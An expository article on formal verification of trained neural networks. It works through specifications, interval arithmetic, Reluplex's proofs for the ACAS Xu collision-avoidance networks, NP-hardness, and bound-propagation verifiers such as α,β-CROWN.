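# Formal verification of neural networks: what can be proved about a trained network, and what the proofs leave open

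## What it means to prove a property of a trained network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set. The idea comes from hardware and software engineering, where automated proof is well established. Testing is weaker because each test checks the condition for only one input. Network inputs are usually lists of real numbers, so even a small region of the input space contains infinitely many inputs, and testing cannot cover them all.

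The subject took shape after about 2014, when researchers found that image classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly, often invisibly, from a correctly classified image but that the network puts in another class. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a case in which changing one pixel to green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. A network can do well on test images and still have adversarial examples, so people began to look for ways to prove that there are none. Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was among the first attempts. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared its successors since 2020.

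In all this work the proof is about the network, whereas in AI-assisted proof about ordinary software the network only helps to write or check the proof. One project can involve both. Two researchers used the coding assistant Claude Code to build Vibecheck, a proof program that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

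### The network as a fixed function

After training, a network's weights are fixed, and the network is a function f that takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard layout. Each layer takes the previous layer's output z, computes Wz + b with its own weight matrix W and list of offsets b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network with ReLUs is piecewise linear, rather than the single linear map it would be without the nonlinear step.

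One could in principle write f out as a single long formula, so a precise claim about f is a mathematical statement, either true or false. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an instance small enough to prove by eye, a network with three hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

This network returns the larger of its two inputs for every pair of real numbers, because the last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first term adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and zero otherwise.

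Bollig also gives a second network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These outputs are all close to the maximum of the two inputs, but the network does not approximate the maximum for every input. For (−5, −5), where the maximum is −5, it returns 0.07, because all three hidden neurons are at zero and only the offset of the last layer is left.

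### Specifications

A verification problem has the general form

for all x in X, the condition P(f(x)) holds.

The *specification* consists of X, a set of allowed inputs, and P, a condition on the output. A *counterexample* is an allowed input whose output breaks P, and a single one makes the claim false. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which f(x) = x, the allowed inputs are every x within 0.1 of 1, and the claim is that f(x) ≥ 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample.

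The simplest kind of specification is a bound on the network's output. Collins Aerospace supplied VNN-COMP with networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a window of sensor readings. Some of the accompanying specifications require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

*Local robustness* is a property of classifiers, networks that give each class a score and choose the class with the highest one. For an input x₀ that the network puts in class c and a distance ε, the *perturbation radius*, X is the set of all inputs that differ from x₀ by at most ε in every coordinate, and P requires the score of c to exceed every other score. One VNN-COMP benchmark applies this to 32 × 32 pixel colour images, each with 3,072 colour values, and sets ε = 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale. In images that an ordinary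 file can store, each value can only drop one step, stay the same or rise one step, so X contains up to 3³⁰⁷² such images, a number with 1,466 digits.

Monotonicity requires that a larger input never gives a smaller output. For example, database systems can use networks to estimate how many rows a query will return, and an estimate that shrinks as the query widens is wrong. Because monotonicity compares two inputs, it must be rewritten to fit the general form. We put two copies of f side by side, let X be the set of pairs (x, x′) with x ≤ x′, and let P compare the two outputs. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) lists monotonicity among the properties that need such a product of inputs or networks. The first version of VNN-COMP's specification language had no way to apply one network twice, and its replacement appeared only in 2026.

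Specifications also differ in how much of the input space they cover. A local property concerns the surroundings of one given point, such as one photograph. Monotonicity can be local too, as in the Collins networks, where it covers shifts of 5% to 20% from one recorded series of readings. Proofs of local properties do not carry over from point to point, so proofs for ten thousand test images leave the property unproved around other images. Other specifications cover the whole input space. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve contains safety certificates for control systems, and each certificate must be valid in every state within the system's bounds. This is easier to prove because a state in this benchmark consists of only two to six numbers.

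Local robustness does not extend to the whole input space in any simple way. No classifier that gives at least two different answers on a connected space of inputs can assign the same class to every pair of inputs within ε of each other. If you go from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog in steps no longer than ε, the class has to change at some step, and the inputs just before and after that step are within ε of each other but have different classes. This is one reason to state robustness around chosen points, usually test images whose correct class is on record.

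A more general difficulty is defining "correct". In Bollig's example, an animal classifier is presumably correct when it recognises a dog as a dog and a cat as a cat, but it is extremely hard to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. People can write down partial requirements, such as robustness, fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in sex or ethnicity get the same decision) and equivalence (a small network agrees with the larger one it is meant to replace). A proof establishes only the requirement as written, so a network that labels every picture a cat is locally robust at every point and for every ε, even though it misclassifies every dog.

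### Proved, violated or undecided

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to find either a proof or a counterexample. It returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means the condition holds for all of X. "Violated" means the verifier found a counterexample. "Undecided" means the verifier ran out of time or its method was too coarse, so the result doesn't show whether the condition holds. Many tools instead report whether a counterexample exists, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) in their output means proved and "sat" means violated.

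A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats the requirement that counterexamples be genuine as part of soundness, while Liu and colleagues treat it as part of completeness. The difference matters little, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A bare verdict of "proved" cannot be checked this way, so soundness matters more. But soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that answers "undecided" to every question is sound. Completeness assumes unlimited time, so a complete verifier with a two-minute limit will also leave some questions open.

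In VNN-COMP, a verifier earns 10 points for correctly proving or refuting a property, gets nothing for leaving it undecided, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. In 2026 the regular track had 3,373 problems, each a network with a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of them and refuted 1,182, which leaves 209 without a correct verdict. This high rate does not measure the share of real-world questions that verifiers can settle. According to the benchmark authors' own descriptions, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, several had shrunk or simplified their networks so that verifiers could handle them, and others had filtered out the easy cases.

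An *attack* is a search for a counterexample. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from a point in X and uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small step brings the output closest to violating P. It takes the step, moves the point back into X if the step led outside, and repeats. Finding a counterexample disproves P, but failing to find one does not prove P, because the search may have missed one. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, so the search can stop where no small step brings the output closer to violating P, even if a counterexample exists elsewhere in X.

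Researchers can produce such misses on purpose. When one verifier claims a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the claim is hard to test. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with a set of problems whose answers are known. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in the benchmark's 2025 version had a counterexample, and the designers had made some of the counterexamples hard for projected gradient descent to find. Anyone who treated a failed attack as a proof would have accepted false statements on these problems. The problems are synthetic, so they do not show how often attacks miss counterexamples in networks trained for ordinary purposes.

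SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, spreads sample points evenly over X, uses optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports "unsat" if the resulting range of outputs satisfies P. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The true range of outputs may extend beyond the range found from samples. Many samples without a violation can support a statistical claim, but a proof needs a range that certainly contains every possible output, even if it is too wide.

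### A proof attempt by hand

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to obtain such a range. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output,

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

let both inputs range over [−1, 1], and let the specification be y ≤ 3.

The specification is true. Each ReLU is the larger of zero and its argument, so the sum of the two ReLUs is the largest of the four sums that one can form by taking one entry from each:

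y = max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁)

None of the four entries can exceed 2 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The input (1, 0) gives y = 1 + 1 = 2, so the maximum is 2.

This argument depended on a convenient feature of one small formula. A verifier needs a procedure that runs on any network. Interval arithmetic replaces every number in the computation by a lower and an upper bound and carries the bounds forward through the layers. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, one multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound. For the upper bound one does the reverse. A ReLU never decreases, so one simply applies it to both ends of the interval. On the example this gives:

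1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least −1 + (−1) = −2 and at most 1 + 1 = 2.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least −1 − 1 = −2 and at most 1 − (−1) = 2.
3. The ReLU turns each interval [−2, 2] into [0, 2].
4. The output y is at least 0 + 0 = 0 and at most 2 + 2 = 4.

Every step is valid, so y ≤ 4 is a theorem about this network. Whether y ≤ 3 remains undecided, because the interval [0, 4] contains values above 3 but the procedure has produced no input that leads to one. Liu and colleagues explain that a computed set of outputs that is too large can extend beyond the permitted set even when the true set of outputs lies inside it. Interval arithmetic is therefore sound but incomplete.

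The excess comes from step 4. The bounds in steps 1 and 2 are exact, but x₁ + x₂ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and x₁ − x₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so y could equal 4 only if x₂ were 1 and −1 at once. An interval gives a neuron's maximum value but not the inputs that produce it, so step 4 adds the two upper bounds as if the neurons varied independently.

Plotting a = x₁ + x₂ against b = x₁ − x₂ shows the loss. Since a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂, the pairs (a, b) that can occur fill the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2. The two intervals allow every pair in the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], which contains the diamond and has twice its area. The bound of 4 comes from the square's corner (2, 2), which no input of the network produces.

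In a deep network, each layer starts from the widened intervals of the one before, so the extra width can grow quickly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, studied networks that recognise handwritten digits. They compared bounds computed with a tighter method throughout to bounds computed with interval arithmetic for some of the inner layers. The output bounds differed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by up to 792 in a network with six such layers.

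Wide intervals are sometimes enough to prove a property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang extend the same two neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with a second layer, p = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and q = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂), and outputs y₁ = p and y₂ = −2p − q. They use a tighter method to prove y₁ ≥ y₂ on the whole square of inputs, but plain intervals also suffice. Since z₁ and z₂ lie in [0, 2], p lies in [0, 8] and q in [0, 4], so y₁ is never below 0 and y₂ is never above it. Intervals ignore the dependence between neurons, and whether that prevents a proof depends on how much margin the specification leaves. The bound y ≤ 3 leaves too little, so proving it requires tighter bounds or splitting the input square into cases.

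## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: exact proofs by case analysis

Interval arithmetic could not settle whether y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) stays below 3. The proof by hand settled it with what was in effect a case analysis. A ReLU is *active* when its argument is zero or more and *inactive* when it is negative. Each of the four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs gives one of the four formulas in that proof. For example, y = 2x₁ when both are active.

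A proof by case analysis involves no approximation, because it follows the network exactly in every case. But the number of cases doubles with each ReLU. Each one can be active or inactive, so 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) nevertheless obtained exact proofs for networks with 300 ReLUs that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

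### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The designers of a newer system, ACAS X, modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and computed which advice best reduces the risk of collision without raising needless alarms. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises on horizontal turns. Its developers stored the computed advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware.

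A neural network that approximates the table needs far less memory. The developers first trained a single network and later trained an array of 45 to make lookups faster. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

The advice depends on seven quantities. Five of them are inputs to every network:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
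- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The other two variables are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds, and the previous advisory, which has five possible values. Each of the 9 × 5 = 45 combinations has its own network, with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Each network's five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score, whereas classifiers usually pick the highest.

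Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network, unlike a lookup table, also gives advice at every point between the table's entries.

### Properties as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. The allowed inputs are those with

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60,

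and the condition is that the clear-of-conflict score is at most 1500. The distance is about 17 kilometres.

Property 3 concerns an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the aircraft:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.

Here the clear-of-conflict score must not be the lowest of the five. A relative heading of π (about 3.14) would mean the two aircraft are flying in exactly opposite directions.

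Property 7 applies to the network used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and 100 seconds remain until the loss of vertical separation. It covers every direction and heading, distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1200 feet per second. It requires that neither strong turn ever has the lowest score. This condition is as simple as property 3's, but it covers a far larger set of inputs.

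### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which for property 3 is an input in the stated ranges whose clear-of-conflict score is no higher than any of the other four scores. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

Everything in this search except the ReLUs is a linear equation or inequality. Reluplex therefore gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output. Linear equations with the network's weights as coefficients connect the f's of one layer to the b's of the next, and Reluplex keeps the requirement f = max(0, b) separate.

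The *simplex method*, a standard procedure for linear constraints, handles the linear part. It keeps a current value for every variable and a table of equations that express some variables in terms of the others. When a variable is outside its permitted range, the method changes another variable in the same equation to bring it back, and rewrites the table where necessary. If no variable in the equation can move in the direction needed, the constraints have no solution. In the example above, y = 2x₁ when both neurons are active. A counterexample to y ≤ 3 needs y above 3, but x₁ cannot exceed 1, so y is at most 2 and this case contains no counterexample.

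Reluplex extends the simplex method by letting b and f temporarily violate f = max(0, b) and repairing them later. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons with arguments b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, and the output y = f₁ + f₂. They ask whether any x in [0, 1] gives a y in [0.5, 1].

1. All variables start at 0. This is too low for y, so Reluplex sets y to 0.5.
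2. The equation y = f₁ + f₂ is now off by 0.5. Reluplex corrects it by raising f₁ to 0.5.
3. The linear constraints hold again, but f₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is still 0. Reluplex repairs this pair by raising b₁ to 0.5.
4. Because b₁ = x, the input x has to rise to 0.5, and because b₂ = −x, b₂ has to fall to −0.5.
5. The second pair is correct as it stands, since max(0, −0.5) = 0 = f₂. The search ends with x = 0.5 and y = 0.5.

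The search never had to split into cases, but repairs can also continue indefinitely, with each one breaking another pair, so Reluplex counts them. After five repairs of the same pair, it splits the problem in two. In one half b ≥ 0 and f = b, in the other b ≤ 0 and f = 0, and both halves have one fewer ReLU to resolve. In the worst case, Reluplex splits on every ReLU, leaving only linear problems, which the simplex method can always decide. The procedure is therefore sound and complete, provided that the arithmetic is exact. The implementation used ordinary floating-point numbers, which round, and its developers acknowledge that soundness is therefore not guaranteed.

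Two further techniques reduce the number of cases. Reluplex computes bounds on the variables during the search, much as interval arithmetic does, and a ReLU whose argument has a positive lower bound must be active, so it needs no split. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the phases of all the others. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If it finds a contradiction after eight nested splits, but the fifth split already caused it, Reluplex abandons the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

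Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still splits on ReLU phases, and it can also produce proofs for a separate program to check. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) extended it to reuse combinations of phases that it ruled out in earlier runs. Suppose Marabou has shown that no counterexample within a distance of 0.1 from some input has neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. The same is true within 0.05, since every input that close is also within 0.1, so a second run on the smaller region can skip that combination. On tasks that consist of many related questions, such as finding the largest radius at which a network is robust, this made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

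### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Properties 1 to 4 apply to many of the 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 each apply to one. The table gives the results Katz and colleagues report, with the total computing time for the runs that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: clear-of-conflict score at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 109.6 |
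| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never scores worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: not clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
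| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder near, previously weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved the property for 130 of the 171 network-property pairs, refuted it for 36 and did not finish on the other 5. The finished runs took about ten days in total.

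Of the two properties with counterexamples, property 8 exposed a real defect, an input on which the network's advice contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already hinted at this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They decided that the counterexample to property 2 was due to a faulty specification. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get a poor clear-of-conflict score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers considered this acceptable.

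The researchers also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. For one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at a perturbation radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and just over four hours at 0.1. A larger radius leaves more ReLUs undetermined, so there are more cases to examine. Proving robustness over the whole input space requires two copies of the network side by side, and Reluplex could do this only for small networks.

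### A ReLU with a yes-or-no variable

Case analysis can also be left to a general-purpose optimiser. *Mixed-integer* solvers handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and one such variable is enough to describe a ReLU. Let y = ReLU(x), suppose that x lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0, and let d be 0 or 1. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·d and y ≤ x − l·(1 − d).

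If d = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x, the active phase. If d = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x then forces x to be zero or negative, which is the inactive phase. When l is positive or u is negative, the phase is already known and d is unnecessary.

The bounds strongly affect the solver's speed. A mixed-integer solver usually begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, since this may settle the question without splitting it into cases. The constraints then allow y to be as large as u(x − l)/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, the input x = 0 permits y up to 1, although the true value is 0. With l = −1000 and u = 1000, the same input permits y up to 500, which barely constrains y.

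Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with the commercial solver Gurobi and four SMT solvers, which are general programs for deciding logical formulas that involve arithmetic. They used eight easy questions, all with solutions, and a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. Gurobi solved three in a second each and timed out on the rest, apparently whenever it had to split into cases. Two of the SMT solvers solved two questions each, and the other two solved none.

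The Gurobi encoding used the same very large constant for every ReLU in place of l and u. A mixed-integer solver with good bounds would therefore probably have done better in the comparison. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, still uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds by a different method.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a counterexample is easy to confirm. Given the phase of every ReLU, only a linear problem is left, which computers can solve efficiently. To show that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, they rewrote a problem already known to be that hard as a question about a network.

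The known problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether one can make a logical formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable, where the formula is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. A small example is

(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not p" becomes 1 − p, and each clause becomes one ReLU:

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

y₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q) − r) = 1 − ReLU(p + q − r − 1)

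Each yᵢ is 1 if its clause is true and 0 if it is false. Because of the ReLU, a clause with two or three true alternatives still counts only once. The formula is true exactly when y₁ + y₂ = 2, for example at p = 1, q = 0, r = 0. At p = q = 1, r = 0, the second clause is false and the sum is 1.

A network accepts fractions as well, and they would spoil the construction. If every input is ½, the three alternatives of any clause add up to 1½, so all clauses of all formulas count as true. To exclude fractions, add a second output, the sum over all inputs x of

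½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x).

For x in [0, 1], this expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The specification is that, for all inputs in [0, 1], either the first output is below 2 or the second is above 0. A counterexample is a choice of truth values that makes the formula true, and a proof shows that there is no such choice. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all 3-SAT formulas, and most computer scientists believe that no such program can exist.

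The original paper's method for excluding fractions does not work, since it still allows ½. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard for networks whose weights and offsets can only be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Restricting verification to simple architectures therefore does not avoid the worst case.

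NP-completeness describes how the effort grows over an endless family of problems. An aircraft carries a fixed set of networks, and the result does not show that any particular one is hard to verify. The construction above needs one input for each logical variable, so with the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network it can encode only a puzzle with 32 possible answers. In practice, the difficulty varies widely among networks of the same size. Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and failed on the other 4, which have the same number of neurons. The 41 proofs took about 1.5 million splits in total, and the average depth of nested splits was at most 69 of the 300 ReLUs for each of the ten properties.

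A property can be harder to prove for one network than for another even when both compute the same function. Ladner and colleagues describe a program, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network to make a property harder to prove without changing the network's outputs. It replaces neurons whose phase never changes over the allowed inputs with neurons whose phase does. VNN-COMP uses some ACAS Xu networks that Relusplitter has rewritten.

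### The same properties with a two-minute limit

The untreated networks are a VNN-COMP benchmark too. The organisers now check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, as the developers of Marabou did, which brings the number of problems to 4 × 45 + 6 = 186. A verifier has 116 seconds for each. In 2026 three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, decided all 186 problems, including the five that Reluplex left unfinished. The property was proved in 139 problems and violated in 47. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, now takes less than two minutes, making it at least 1,500 times faster to check.

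Better algorithms are only part of the explanation. The three verifiers ran on machines with graphics processors, and Reluplex was only a proof of concept. Developers have also had years to tune their programs on these public networks, and Ladner and colleagues aim to reduce tuning in future competitions. Not every modern verifier does well on these problems. SuperSimple, another entrant in 2026, decided fewer than half of them.

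### Single advisories, not collisions

Each proof covers a single use of one network. Property 3 requires only that the best-scored advisory not be "clear of conflict", so a network that advises any of the four turns satisfies it, even if the turn is in the wrong direction.

Property 3 shows how far this is from a proof of safe flight. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet or pass within a second. In that time a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet to the side. If both fly at the same height, their safety depends mostly on the advice given in the preceding seconds, when they were too far apart for property 3 to apply.

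Safe separation depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move in response, so proving it requires a model of their flight in addition to the network. Katz and colleagues left this to future work. They suggested combining their method with an existing analysis that searches for regions where no collision can occur under the lookup-table controller.

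## Image classifiers: bounding outputs layer by layer

Reluplex needed about ten days of computing time for networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and often many thousands of ReLUs, so starting with case splits would take too long. Their verifiers first calculate bounds that are tighter than intervals but still quick to compute, and split into cases only if those bounds do not determine whether the property holds.

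The usual way to compute such bounds is *linear bound propagation*, which encloses each neuron's value between two linear functions of the inputs rather than within an interval. This preserves information about which inputs make the value large or small. Huan Zhang and colleagues published the method in 2018 as CROWN, and Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published an equivalent one, DeepPoly, in 2019.

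### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose that the argument z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is positive or u is negative, the phase is fixed and the ReLU is linear. If l < 0 < u, the phase is undetermined, and the graph of the ReLU has a bend inside the interval. The method then replaces the ReLU by a *relaxation*, which consists of two straight lines with the graph between them. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

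ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

The second inequality holds for every such α, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The values of l and u determine the best upper line, while α can be chosen freely.

In the example y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], both arguments range over [−2, 2]. The upper line is therefore 0.5z + 1 for each ReLU, and

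y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This proves the specification y ≤ 3, which interval arithmetic left undecided with its bound of 4. The bound is tighter because x₂ cancels out.

### Substituting back to the inputs

In a deeper network, the method works backwards from the output. To get an upper bound:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer.
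2. Replace each undetermined ReLU by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace the argument of each ReLU by the weighted sum that defines it. This step is exact.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs are left, and then set each input to the end of its range that makes the expression largest.

The expression ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows why step 2 depends on the sign. Its upper bound combines the upper line of the first ReLU with the lower line of the second, which gives 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 − α(x₁ − x₂). For α = ½ this is x₂ + 1, so the expression is at most 2, a value it reaches at (1, 1). For α = 1 the bound is looser, at 3.

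The upper lines require l and u for every ReLU. In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives them exactly. In later layers, the method treats each ReLU's argument as the output and substitutes back from there, which takes much longer than the final pass for the output. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a program, Luna, that saves some of this work by running interval arithmetic first and skipping every neuron whose phase the intervals already fix.

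Verifying a classifier involves bounding the difference between the score of the correct class and the score of each other class. Luna adds these differences to the network as one more linear layer. If the lower bound of every difference is above zero, the image is locally robust. Bounding the two scores separately would be less precise, because increases shared by both scores would no longer cancel out.

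### Splitting where the bounds are too loose

The true maximum in the example is 2, but the two lines give an upper bound of 3. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) identifies undetermined ReLUs as the main source of imprecision in such methods. The error compounds from layer to layer. *Branch and bound* removes it where necessary by taking one undetermined ReLU at a time, fixing it as active in one case and inactive in the other, and recomputing the bounds for each case.

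To prove y ≤ 2, start with the sign of x₁ + x₂:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is zero. The upper line of the second gives y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 2, so this case is finished.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals its argument, and y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3. This is still too loose, so split on the sign of x₁ − x₂.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

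Three cases cover all four combinations of phases for the two ReLUs. The saving grows with the size of the network. With 100 undetermined ReLUs, a case settled after ten splits covers 2⁹⁰ combinations.

Reluplex also splits on phases, but it solves a linear problem with the simplex method in each case. Branch and bound only computes bounds, which a graphics processor can do for many cases in parallel. Like Reluplex, branch and bound is complete if the arithmetic is exact, because no relaxation is left once all phases are fixed.

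A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, does this for small problems and splits on ReLUs in larger networks. Input splitting suits an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

### α, β and cutting planes

α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and it has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021. The α in its name is the slope of the lower line. The original CROWN picks each slope by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to suit the property. Suppose we want to prove that y in the example is never below x₁. The lower lines give

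y − x₁ ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − x₁.

With both slopes at 0, the right-hand side is −x₁, and with both at 1, it is x₁. Either can be as low as −1. With both at ½, the terms cancel, so the bound is 0 and the property is proved. In a large network, α-CROWN finds good slopes by taking small steps along the gradient of the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound wherever the search stops.

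Better slopes tighten the bounds only up to a point. At the input (1, 0), both arguments in the example are 1, and each upper line allows its ReLU to be 1.5. Any relaxation that treats the two ReLUs separately and leaves both phases open must therefore allow y = 3. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Hadi Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 processor-years computing the best bounds that single-neuron relaxations can give for classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour images. These bounds were not much better than those of the fast methods, and a wide gap remained between the radii at which a verifier could prove robustness and those at which attacks found counterexamples. Later verifiers needed to use more information than one neuron at a time provides.

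The β in α,β-CROWN adds information from case splits to the bounds. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, suppose that backward substitution ends with 2x₁ + x₂. Its maximum over the whole square is 3, at (1, 1), but that input is outside the case. β-CROWN subtracts β(x₁ + x₂) from the expression, with β ≥ 0. Within the case the subtracted term is never positive, so the result is still an upper bound. For β = 1 the expression becomes x₁, and the bound falls from 3 to 1. The program optimises β and α together by gradient steps. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, this removes the need to solve a linear program for each case, and the program can process thousands of cases in one batch.

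*Cutting planes* are inequalities that hold for every real input but that some points in the relaxation violate. In the example, y ≤ x₁ + 1 is a cutting plane. It holds because y is the maximum of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, and none of these exceeds x₁ + 1 on the square. It proves y ≤ 2 without any split, but finding it requires considering both neurons together.

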